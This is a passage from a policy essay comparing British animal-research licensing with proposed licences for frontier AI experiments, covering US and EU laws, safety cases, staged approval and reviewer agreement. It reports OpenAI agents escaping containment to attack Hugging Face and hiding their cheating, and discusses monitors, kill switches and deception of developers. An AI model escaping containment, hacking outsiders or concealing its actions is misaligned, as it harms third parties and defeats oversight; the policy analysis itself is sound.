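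The bill would also ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The deployment ban would cover use inside a company. The bill lists six such traits. Two are the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026). Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

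Senator Bernie Sanders's bill on artificial superintelligence is mainly a prohibition, but part of it resembles licensing. It would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans to the department before development and get its approval before public deployment. Penalties could reach 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass Congress.

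Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the list already describes AI in everyday use. The sponsors said in their own press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and praised the technology's potential for medicine. But if the sponsors are right about current models, the ban on precursor traits would immediately cover the leading ones. That is a serious flaw in a criminal prohibition, but it would matter less in a licensing law, which could let the work continue under conditions. The regulator would still receive a very large number of applications.

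In November Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. This target is narrower, but a bill would have to define it. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it, according to Reason.

### Kinds of activity

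Listing the activities that need a licence would match the 1986 Act most closely, because the Act regulates what a researcher does to an animal. For frontier AI, the list might include giving agents live internet access, using AI to conduct AI research, and using unreleased models inside the company.

The wording of such a list would determine whether it covered a few experiments or nearly all of them. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, cites Anthropic's report that AI systems were completing 26% of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. A rule requiring a licence for such work would therefore have gone from covering a few unusual experiments to covering about a quarter of the company's research and development in five months.

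The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan suggests a narrower line, between handing tasks to AI and automating the whole process. He expects people to remain essential for the hard-to-specify work between tasks, which gives them regular opportunities to check what the AI is doing. He sees danger in a closed loop where AI improves AI without such checks, and argues that this is a more important and practical target for regulation than compute thresholds or superintelligence. His distinction could also supply the definition that Casar's narrower ban lacks, if legislators specified how often a person must review the work and what that person must have the power to stop.

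However, a closed-loop rule alone would apply too late, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without building their successors. Internet access and internal use would have to stay on the list of activities that need a licence, which would bring in most of a frontier laboratory's daily work. To handle that volume, an AI project licence could cover a whole programme of similar experiments, as project licences for animal research do.

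### Four experiments compared

The table applies each trigger to the same four experiments. In this comparison, the compute threshold is taken to apply to training runs, the traits are those listed in the Sanders and Casar bill, and the activities are the three above. The interpretability study examines a model's internal workings to find out how it produces its answers.

| Experiment | Compute threshold | Capability found in testing | List of traits | Kind of activity |
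| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training a new model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Applies before the run starts | Applies only once tests find the ability, perhaps late in the run | Applies if the model will have a listed trait, which the developer can only predict | Applies if AI conducts the research or staff use the unreleased model |
| Fine-tuning an open-weight model on eight chips to stop it refusing | Does not apply | Applies if someone tests the model and finds the ability | Applies if the model has a listed trait, even before the fine-tuning | Does not apply |
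| Testing whether an agent can break into computers | Does not apply, because the test involves no training | Applies if an earlier test found the ability, so the first test escapes | Applies if the agent can get around restrictions and hack | Applies if the agent has live internet access or uses an unreleased model |
| Interpretability study of a released model | Does not apply | Applies if the model has the ability, even if the study never uses it | Applies if the model has a listed trait | Does not apply |

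None of these triggers covers all three riskier experiments while reliably leaving out the interpretability study. The compute threshold covers only the training run. The list of traits could cover all four experiments, because it describes the model, not what the researcher does with it. Animal law avoids this mistake by also basing the licence requirement on what the researcher does, so nobody needs a licence to watch a mouse in its cage, even though mice are protected animals.

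A better test could require a licence for any experiment that falls within a published list of activities and may seriously harm outsiders if its containment fails. The list would include training above a compute threshold, which is easy to check in advance. It would also include removing a model's safeguards and testing its ability to attack real systems, however much compute they use. Results from earlier model evaluations would help identify which models could do serious harm. A regulator would need power to update the list quickly, just as ministers can already extend the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 to more invertebrates by order.

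This definition would cover the eight-chip experiment, but the regulator would still have to find the person running it. "Serious harm" is also a much vaguer threshold than the insertion of a needle. The regulator would have to explain the term through worked examples and give early rulings on doubtful cases, and some companies would probably test the term's limits.

### Exemptions for academic and safety research

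Universities have a reasonable case for an exemption. They have far less computing power than the leading companies, and their researchers can check those companies' claims independently. A wait of 40 working days, the normal limit for deciding on a British animal project licence, could use up much of a short research contract, while a large company could work on something else in the meantime. Anderljung and colleagues' warning that regulation might strengthen the leading companies is especially relevant to universities.

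But the risk depends on the experiment, not on who employs the researcher. Universities can afford to fine-tune open-weight models, for example. A blanket exemption for universities would also encourage companies to pass their riskiest studies to academic partners. The 1986 Act gives universities no such exemption, since it covers educational as well as scientific purposes. Lower fees and faster decisions for small projects would meet most of the academic objection without leaving dangerous work unlicensed.

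It is harder to decide whether safety research should need a licence. If researchers needed permission to look for dangerous behaviour while product teams worked without a licence, the law would slow the people most likely to discover a problem. But safety researchers often have to bring out dangerous behaviour to study it, and the attack on Hugging Face began in a safety exercise. A company can also describe almost any test of a model's abilities as safety work. Animal law makes no exception for good intentions, as its rule on anaesthetics shows.

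Exempting particular methods would be safer than exempting particular motives. Under the Home Office guidance, marking a rodent's ear to identify it is not a regulated procedure, even if a scientist then uses the leftover tissue for a genetic test. Cutting off the tip of a mouse's tail to get a sample is regulated, because it is likely to cause harm above the threshold. An AI regulator could similarly exempt studies that only read a model's internal activity while it processes a fixed set of texts, with no tools, no internet access and no further training. If the researchers then used their findings to switch off the model's refusals, they would need a licence for that step.

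## Licensing the laboratory

A laboratory licence would be the AI counterpart of an establishment licence. A company or university would need one before hosting a licensable experiment, meaning an experiment that needs all three licences. No government appears to have written such a licence, so the version here combines the conditions the Home Office attaches to animal laboratories with duties that AI laws and bills place on developers.

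### What the licence would require

The company would hold the licence, but one senior executive would be accountable for it and have the authority to stop an experiment that colleagues want to continue. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, mention a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board, which is a possible model for this role. An officer who reported to the head of research would have to oversee their own boss's work.

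Most of the named persons in animal law have obvious counterparts in an AI laboratory. A compliance officer would make sure the laboratory keeps to its licence. A security officer would protect the models' weights (the numbers that training produces) and control who can copy them. A training officer would make sure staff can set up a test safely before they do it unsupervised. The vet has no direct equivalent, but a containment officer from outside the research team could do a similar job, watching tests and ending them if necessary. Vets can contact a government inspector directly, and the containment officer would need the same right.

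The licence would also list the approved computing facilities and the kinds of test that each may host. AI tests could be assigned graded safety levels, like those already used in laboratories that handle pathogens. A study in which a model only answers written questions might need little more than secure storage for the weights. A test of whether agents can break into computers might need a network with no route to the internet, a second person to check the settings before each run, and logs that the agents cannot alter. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face because they found a way out of their containment, so an independent check for ways out would probably be the most valuable condition in the licence.

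Dangerous tests would also need a reliable off switch. In July 2026 two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

Incident reporting is harder to specify. One attempt is in the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress whose July version the office of Rep. Trahan outlines in a *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

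- someone steals a model's weights or gets unauthorised access to them;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed for the purpose, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, warns that people can argue for years over the word "critical". Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, officials still had not settled the definition of a reportable incident.

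Animal researchers avoid part of this problem because their reports under Standard Condition 18 compare what happened with what the project licence predicted. A laboratory licence doesn't contain predictions for individual experiments, so on its own it would have to rely on a general definition, which is likely to miss small surprises.

Staff also need a way to raise concerns without going through their manager. California's SB 53 requires large developers to give employees who work on the most serious risks an anonymous internal channel. *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), a federal proposal from June, had a section protecting AI whistleblowers from retaliation, but the July summary of the FRONTIER Act does not mention any such protection. A laboratory licence could make retaliation a breach of its conditions, so that the regulator could act against the company without waiting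 for the employee to sue.

### What counts as the place

Suppose a company in London rents chips in Norway and Texas. A researcher at the London office starts a test, and scheduling software sends half the agents to each site. In animal research, the place to license is wherever the animal is, but here it could be the office, either data centre, or wherever the company stores the model's weights.

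A laboratory licence would work better if it covered the developer's computing environment rather than each building separately. Animal laboratories already have to amend their licences often as their rooms change, and scheduling software can move an AI test between machines in minutes. The environment would include all the machines, accounts and networks that the developer controls under one set of rules on access and containment. The developer could move work freely within it but would need permission to connect it to anything outside.

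The regulator would still need a list of the sites, because someone with physical access to the machines may be able to steal the weights despite the software rules. The developer and the company that owns the data centre would have different duties. The developer decides what the agents may do and which networks they can reach, while the owner controls the doors, the hardware and the maintenance staff.

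A British inspector would have the power to enter the London office but not a data centre in Texas. The licence could therefore allow the developer to rent only from data centres that agree by contract to be inspected, or that a foreign authority inspects to a similar standard. This works as long as the developer has something in Britain to lose. If a foreign company with no British staff rented chips in Britain, the regulator would have to act through the data centre's owner.

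CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains that California's failed bill SB 1047 would have imposed duties on companies that supply computing power, whereas California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act bind only developers. ControlAI's compute licence would also cover suppliers. None of these could reach a developer that moved both its staff and its chips abroad. Reaching one would require an agreement between governments.

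Some experiments have to take place outside the approved environment, for example to study how agents behave on the open internet. An AI developer could identify and justify the outside location in its application, as scientists who study wild animals do. It would also need consent from the owner of any outside system it intended to test.

### The case for licensing only the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan provide the best argument for stopping at this tier, although they do not propose a licence. They want the law to apply to large developers as companies rather than to particular models or uses. Their sample wording covers anyone who spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion on frontier research in a calendar year. They leave open the developers' duties, which could range from disclosing risky activities to meeting requirements like those for nuclear power stations, which include a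 licence for each site, continuous inspections, and security clearances and formal training for operators.

One argument for licensing laboratories rests on a comparison between banks and drug makers. A drug takes years to develop, and once it has left the factory, nothing the manufacturer does will normally make it more dangerous. But a safe financial product can become risky overnight if the bank's procedures fail. Frontier AI is more like banking in this respect, because developers keep changing their models, the software around them and how they use them.

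A developer can also create risks that have little to do with any particular model. It might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, fail to notice a saboteur among its staff, or quietly abolish the internal body that was supposed to prevent such things. Rules that assessed each model separately could also miss the danger of combining them. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a highly capable agent that lacks secret knowledge about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has it.

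Regulating the company also avoids disputes about what counts as a new model, since developers often build systems by adjusting and combining old ones. The company would regularly report any major new capability or dangerous tendency in anything it was training, storing or using, and would report especially risky decisions as it made them. It would also have less reason to avoid looking for dangerous abilities, because it would be regulated whether or not it found any.

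Much of this also counts against project licences. If regulators struggle to say where one model ends and another begins, they will have similar trouble with research projects whose plans change every week. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that the United States has only five to ten frontier developers. A small team of inspectors could get to know ten companies well and require each to review its own experiments and train its own researchers.

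Companies might try to stay below the spending threshold by dividing their research among subsidiaries. The paper replies that banking and labour law already have ways to treat linked companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. A more serious difficulty is that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, and the paper concedes that it has no very good answer for those. A researcher who removes an open-weight model's safeguards on eight chips would spend far less than $1 billion. A laboratory licence based on the kind of experiment would cover that researcher, but the regulator would then have many more than ten laboratories to supervise.

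### What a laboratory licence leaves open

OpenAI would very probably have held a laboratory licence when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Good containment rules might have prevented the attack. But a laboratory licence alone would not have required anyone outside the company to ask beforehand whether the exercise needed more than a thousand agents.

Withdrawing the licence would also be a clumsy penalty, because it would stop every licensable experiment at the company, including safety research. A regulator would therefore be reluctant to do it. The animal research regulator already seems to make little use of its most severe sanctions, and an AI regulator overseeing only ten companies would find it even harder to close one. It could instead fine the company or restrict a single model, but if it restricted a model, it would already be regulating particular work.

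A laboratory licence would also give the regulator little power over individual researchers. If someone knowingly switched off a safeguard, the company could dismiss them, but their next employer might never find out. The licence could require companies to check references and report dismissals for serious breaches. That would come close to a register of individuals, but without the entry requirements or the right to contest a decision that come with a personal licence.

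### The rules in force

By December 2026 several of these duties were already law, but developers did not need permission before starting work. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the models and their physical infrastructure. The Act generally excludes research and testing done before a model goes on the market or into service, when many of the experiments at issue here take place.

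SB 53 comes closer to regulating the laboratory. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, developers must publish a safety framework covering internal governance, incident response and the protection of unreleased weights, and review it every year. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds broadly similar requirements in New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. In all three states, developers can start work without a regulator's approval.

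The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, up to a month after they must choose their auditors.

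An internal safety team and an outside auditor resemble a named compliance officer and an inspector, except that the company chooses and pays both. Two weeks before the Accord, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations anticipated this weakness in a letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). They wrote that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow" and that audits should be mandatory and independent.

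The administration has also used something like a licence without publishing rules for it. In August, ARI wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A developer in that position faces the delay of licensing without knowing how to pass.

### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major frontier AI bills before Congress other than the proposed ban on superintelligence. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

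The FRONTIER Act focuses on companies. Its July version had three tiers. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on it and disclose critical incidents. A company with revenue above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would also have to register, adopt a safety framework and be audited annually. The spending threshold, which counts affiliated companies together, averages about $333 million a year, a third of the figure in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example. These companies would also have to disclose who owns them, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill.

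The third tier would begin at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Companies in this tier would have to give an outside verifier continuous access to their records. The verifier would judge whether their precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This judgment resembles the harm-benefit analysis for animal projects, but it applies to a model and the company's overall precautions rather than to a planned experiment.

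In an emergency, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, or 90 days on a full one. Violating such an order could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day. Rep. Lori Trahan published a revised outline in November. Hashim and colleagues describe the revised bill as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

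Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. In September, he had praised the idea of putting independent monitors inside AI companies (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). The Act is the only one of the three that Hashim and colleagues call a full licensing regime, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The licence would cover the model's release, so an experiment on an unreleased model would not need one.

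The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would give the government the most control inside the laboratory. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal or public use. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. But most of the measures would take 18 months to start, a long delay at the current pace of AI progress.

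There also need to be enough evaluators inside a company to keep up. The Institute for Security and Technology made this point about an earlier proposal for compulsory government tests, under which a developer could release its model if the testers missed their deadline. A licensing law could instead make the developer wait, but a staff shortage would then delay safe work too.

The bills' prospects are uncertain. Democrats won both chambers in November, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but President Trump can veto what they pass. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Rep. Celeste Maloy. Companies are also lobbying for their own versions. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged a leaked draft from Anthropic much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that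 it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release.

### Britain and the reach of each scheme

The British government already runs a three-licence system for animal research, but it has no immediate plan for one in AI. In a speech on 30 November 2026, published by the Prime Minister's Office as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) that Burnham wanted international principles before a dedicated British bill. A parliamentary committee had called for such a bill in September.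 A compact could help with data centres abroad if it let countries rely on each other's inspections, but principles alone would not give inspectors the right to enter them.

| Scheme | Status in December 2026 | Person | Project | Place or organisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | In force | No licence | No approval of experiments; developers must evaluate models | Duties on the developer, including security of physical infrastructure |
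| SB 53 | In force | No licence; protects whistleblowers | No approval of experiments | Published safety framework and incident reports |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | No licence | No known approval of experiments | Internal safety teams and outside auditors |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | No licence | Emergency orders can stop work on a model | Registration, audits and outside verifiers for large companies (July version) |
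| MONITOR Act | Bill | No licence | Approval before a model's release | Outside verifiers |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | No licence | Tests before internal or public use of a model | Government evaluators inside the company |
| British policy | No dedicated bill | No licence | None | International principles first |

None of these schemes appears to license individual researchers. The FRONTIER Act would license the outside organisations that check developers, so a firm would need the government's permission to assess a dangerous experiment, although the people running the experiment would need none.

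## Licensing the project

Under a laboratory licence, a regulator decides where dangerous AI experiments may take place, and the company decides which ones to run. A project licence would give the regulator a say in that choice. The simplest way to find out what such a licence could achieve is to draft an application and try to assess it.

### An application for agent-run research

Suppose a laboratory wants AI agents to design and run model-training experiments for six months. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes a real study of this kind, in which language models worked on "weak-to-strong supervision", the problem of training a capable model with feedback from a less capable one. People may face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI that outperforms them.

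The imaginary laboratory wants to work on the same problem. It needs a project licence because AI agents using an unreleased model would conduct the research, and they might seriously harm outsiders if their containment failed.

| Part of the application | What the laboratory states |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose | To find out whether agents can discover a better way to train a strong model with feedback from a weak one |
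| Methods | Up to 200 agents propose experiments, write the training code, run it on six small open-weight models and choose what to try next; two researchers review the results |
| Compute limits | 10^24 operations in total, and 10^22 in any single run |
| Access limits | No route to the internet; the agents cannot copy or retrain the model they run on, or change the logs of their own actions |
| When work stops | A trained model scores well above its starting version in tests of hacking or biological weapons knowledge; a new method halves the compute needed to train a model to a given standard; or an agent tries to get round an access limit |
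| Safer alternatives | People design the experiments and agents only run them; the agents run on a released model with a longer record; ten agents do the work instead of 200 |
| Expected benefit | A one-in-four chance of clearly beating the best published method |
| Reporting | Immediate notice if work stops; notice within 72 hours of anything the application did not predict; a final report comparing forecasts with results |

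Sixty-four chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second would use up the total in about six months. The total is enough for 100 runs of the maximum size, or 10,000 runs a hundredth as large, each lasting 26 minutes. It is a tenth of the EU's threshold, so a law based on training compute alone would not cover any of the programme.

The safer alternatives correspond to the three Rs in animal research, and the laboratory would have to explain why each one is inadequate. It could reject experiments designed by people because they would not show whether agents can design experiments. It would have more difficulty rejecting the released model. If that model could do most of the same research, the regulator could reasonably require its use, just as animal law allows experiments on monkeys only when no other species is suitable.

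### What a reviewer could judge

A reviewer could check most of the limits. Checking the compute figures takes arithmetic, and an independent engineer could look for ways out of the network. The reviewer could also ask whether the laboratory has measured the models' starting scores, since without them nobody would know when to stop.

The reviewer can also easily assess whether supervision is adequate. If the agents complete 10,000 runs in 26 weeks, the two researchers will each have about 190 to check every week. That leaves about 12 minutes per run if they do nothing else, so the reviewer would probably ask for more staff or fewer runs.

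The reviewer could not assess the experiments, because the agents would devise them only after the licence was granted. An application to inject mice names the substance or at least the procedure, whereas this one mainly describes who will choose the procedures. The reviewer also could not tell whether the stopping tests would reveal a dangerous ability, or how likely the agents were to find a gap in the network that the engineer had missed.

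Animal researchers have a milder version of this problem. NC3Rs, Britain's national centre for the three Rs, reviewed the project licence form for the Home Office. Its report, *Rethinking the project licence application and assessment process to maximise 3Rs impacts* (2026), found that applicants have to describe their plans either too generally to be informative or so precisely that the description soon becomes inaccurate. Some licences run to several hundred pages. The report recommends, among other things, that applicants describe each step by its effect on the animal's welfare, with less technical detail.

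A licence application for an AI project could likewise focus on which machines the agents can reach, which models they can change and which data they can read. That description would stay accurate even as the agents changed their methods.

### Harm-benefit analysis when nobody knows the odds

In most animal research, scientists can predict the harm fairly well, and the benefit is the gamble. In the agent programme, both are uncertain.

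Let *B* be the expected benefit, *H* the damage if the agents escape and *p* the probability that they do. On a simple harm-benefit analysis, the regulator should approve the programme if *B* is greater than *p* × *H*. For example, if reviewers value the benefit at £2 million and the damage at £1 billion, the regulator should approve the programme only when the probability of escape is below 1 in 500.

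One expert might put the probability at 1 in 100,000, which makes the expected harm £10,000, far less than the benefit. Another might put it at 1 in 100, which makes the expected harm £10 million, five times the benefit. Whether the project is approved then depends entirely on an estimate that neither expert can show to be correct.

Experience would not settle the argument soon. About 1,500 similar programmes would have to finish without an escape to give 95% confidence that the escape rate was below 1 in 500, and the agents would have changed long before then.

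The calculation shows what would help even if *p* remains unknown. If the laboratory could limit the possible damage to £100 million, for example by choosing agents with weak hacking skills, the programme would be worth approving at any probability below 1 in 50. A reviewer can ask for that change without deciding which expert is right.

The animal regulator also has trouble with probability, because the severity of a procedure depends partly on how much suffering is "likely". The Animals in Science Committee's *Report of the Licence Analysis Subgroup* (2020) found that people interpreted the word differently and called for clearer definitions.

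A flat prohibition, like the ban on procedures on great apes, needs no estimate of probability. An AI law could ban projects that give agents both live internet access and the ability to copy their own weights. But a ban also stops the valuable projects in its scope, so it suits only a few especially dangerous combinations.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms write them. In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of American law, Mark and Scher (2025) expect that an approval system would require developers to make a safety case for a model's release before they began developing it.

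For the agent programme, the main claim would be that the agents will not seriously harm anyone outside the laboratory. The laboratory might support it with three narrower claims:

- The agents cannot get out. An outside team spent two weeks trying to break through the containment and failed.
- Agents that did get out could do little damage. They performed poorly in hacking tests.
- Staff would notice an attempt and stop it. When colleagues planted 100 forbidden actions in the logs, the monitoring system caught 99.

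This gives a reviewer something specific to challenge. For example, the outside team may have been less skilled than the agents, or the planted actions may have been too obvious. The laboratory has to answer such objections with better evidence, and nobody has to decide how much a research result is worth.

The weak point is how the claims fit together. If each of the three protections fails independently once in 100 times, all three fail together once in a million. But an agent clever enough to find a way out is also more likely to be good at hacking and at hiding its tracks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also tried to hide their cheating. If the three failures tend to coincide, the true figure could be close to 1 in 100, so a reviewer should spend more time on what the protections have in common than on each one separately.

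A regulator that relied only on safety cases would approve a pointless project if it was safe. That would be a serious fault in animal research, where a pointless experiment certainly hurts animals. In AI, a safe but pointless experiment mostly wastes the company's money. The regulator could therefore ask for a safety case first, and weigh the project's benefits only if a worrying risk remains after the laboratory has taken every reasonable precaution.

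### Staged approval

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* proposes spreading the decision over five phases: planning, preparing to train, training, demonstrating that the model meets its safety requirements, and monitoring it after release. The developer would need the regulator's agreement at the end of each phase. The proposal adapts the process the US Federal Aviation Administration uses to certify new types of aircraft, and covers any model whose developer plans to use more than 10^26 operations in training.

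In the application to begin training, the developer describes the model and its training data, gives a timetable for using the compute, forecasts the model's abilities at several points during training, sets out safety measures and identifies secure sites. The safety measures must be adequate for a model somewhat more capable than forecast.

Each forecast has a margin of error. During training, the developer tests saved copies of the model and must revise the remaining forecasts if a result falls outside the margin. The regulator can then demand tighter security or stop the run. Salvador gives the extreme example of a model that already matches the best in the world a third of the way through training and is still improving. Developers would have a reason to forecast honestly, because overestimating a model's ability would mean paying for security they did not need, while underestimating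 it would risk a pause.

This is an improvement on a single decision at the start. Anyone can check a developer's forecast of a model's score against the result, which they cannot do with a claim that the agents have a 1 in 500 chance of escaping. A run of bad forecasts is a good reason to stop, even if nothing has gone wrong yet, because it shows that the developer does not understand the system.

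The agent programme would use only a hundredth of Salvador's threshold, so the scheme would not cover it unless the regulator made an exception because the programme is novel. But the same method would be easy to apply to it. The laboratory could start with ten agents for two weeks, with a researcher approving every experiment, then use 50 agents for six weeks and 200 for the remaining 18. Before each increase, it would compare its forecasts with the results and give the regulator a few days to object.

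Stages help less if a dangerous ability appears suddenly. They also need requirements that someone can test. Aviation has precise requirements, such as emergency lights that work for at least ten minutes after a landing. Even so, the Airbus A380 needed 32 special conditions on top of the standard rules. According to Salvador, the main obstacles to the scheme include writing a complete list of requirements for AI and finding reliable tests for them.

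### How well experts judge proposals

Every form of project review depends on people who can judge a plan well. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how often experienced researchers agree about AI safety proposals so that they could test whether AI models could make the same judgements.

Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. An AI model wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences between proposals with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

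| Judgements compared | Agreement |
| --- | --- |
| All judgements before discussion | 53% |
| All judgements after discussion | 49% |
| Only judgements made with strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Final test set: strong confidence, and a gap of at least two points between the proposals | 77% (estimate) |

Experienced researchers' first impressions agreed barely more than half the time, the rate expected if they had chosen at random. Discussion did not raise agreement overall. It helped only when researchers were strongly confident, which was true of fewer than a fifth of the comparisons after discussion. The final set contained 92 pairs of proposals. The best AI model in the study, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time.

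Licensing inspectors might do better than these figures suggest. The researchers were judging the proposals' quality, and people may find it easier to agree about danger. They also spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, whereas an inspector has weeks and can question the applicant. The sample was also small, with only ten people.

Nearly a third of the disagreements arose because one researcher misread the proposal, both found it confusing, or one did not know about earlier work. More time and a better form would fix many of those. They would probably help less with the 23% that came from different expectations, such as whether a technique would work, or the 21% that came from different views about how to weigh importance, novelty and practicality. Inspectors would differ in the same ways when doing a harm-benefit analysis.

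A polished application is not much help either. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI-written research proposals with papers people published in 2026, without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human work in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Laboratories will probably use AI to write their applications, and in the agent programme AI would also generate the ideas for the experiments.

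A regulator should therefore set a low bar for expected benefit. Reviewers can reject a project with no plausible purpose, but they should not be confident of telling a good project from a slightly better one. The study also supports asking two reviewers to judge an application separately before they discuss it, and to record how sure they are.

### Review time and the pace of research

The animal regulator has 40 working days for each round of review, or 55 if the application is complex. According to the Animals in Science Regulation Unit, it had the equivalent of 8.2 full-time inspectors for licensing at the end of 2024. There were 472 new project licences and 905 amendments that year, or about 168 per inspector, and the inspectors also worked on the other licences.

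Forty working days is eight weeks, nearly a third of the agent programme. If the regulator sent the application back once, the two reviews could take 16 weeks, or 22 if the application was complex. Amendments also have a limit of 40 working days, so if the agents found a promising idea just outside the licence in the third month, permission to pursue it might not arrive until the fifth.

In eight weeks, the laboratory's 64 chips could complete about 3,100 of the smaller training runs, too many for an inspector to approve one by one. The application's forecast of what agents can do might also be wrong by the time a regulator finished reviewing it, because the share of its research that Anthropic hands to AI grew very fast in 2026.

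Some of the delay is avoidable. Salvador proposes that the developer and regulator agree on the safety tests while the model is training, so that much of the paperwork causes no delay. NC3Rs recommends a library of standard steps for animal projects, and estimates that its recommended changes would shorten a typical application by about a quarter. An AI regulator could approve a standard containment design once and let many projects refer to it. The chair of the Animals in Science Committee suggested in *Thematic PLA review process* (Robinson, 2025) that the committee review similar applications together, which could save effort but was mainly meant to make its advice more consistent.

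A shorter legal deadline would help only if the regulator had enough staff to meet it. Otherwise the regulator would have to approve projects carelessly or refuse them automatically.

### Broad licences

The usual remedy for delay is a licence broad enough to cover work that nobody has planned in detail. Animal research has a formal version, the "multiple generic" or service licence, which lets a laboratory repeat an established process, such as safety testing, breeding genetically altered mice or producing antibodies, without applying again for each substance or type of mouse. A contract laboratory can get one before it knows which drugs its customers will send.

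This saves a lot of time, but the regulator gives permission without knowing what the work is for. The Animals in Science Committee's *Non-human primates used in service licences* (2024) examined 11 such licences, for tests on monkeys or for the supply of their blood and tissue. It found "a systemic failure" to connect the tests with the identity or intended use of the substances. The regulator weighed the safety data itself as the benefit, whether the substance was a cancer drug or a minor variation on an existing product. Many licences also lacked a detailed explanation of why the work needed monkeys.

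Animal Aid, which campaigns to end animal testing, makes a stronger objection in *Inside the UK's animal testing licensing system*. It says the Home Office told it in 2019 that harm-benefit analysis is "not done on individual experiments", and argues that the government should refuse a licence if nobody can complete the analysis. Customers need the same safety test whichever drug they send, and the harm to the animals may be similar. This is a reasonable defence of the Home Office's practice on the harm side of the analysis, but not on the benefit side.

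The Animals in Science Committee's 2020 report also found "significant variability in quality" among 11 ordinary licences granted in 2017 and 2018, nine for research and two for regulatory testing. Some did not explain clearly why the work needed so many animals or what new knowledge it would produce. The committee thought the severity ratings were generally right, and stressed that it was judging the documents, not the research.

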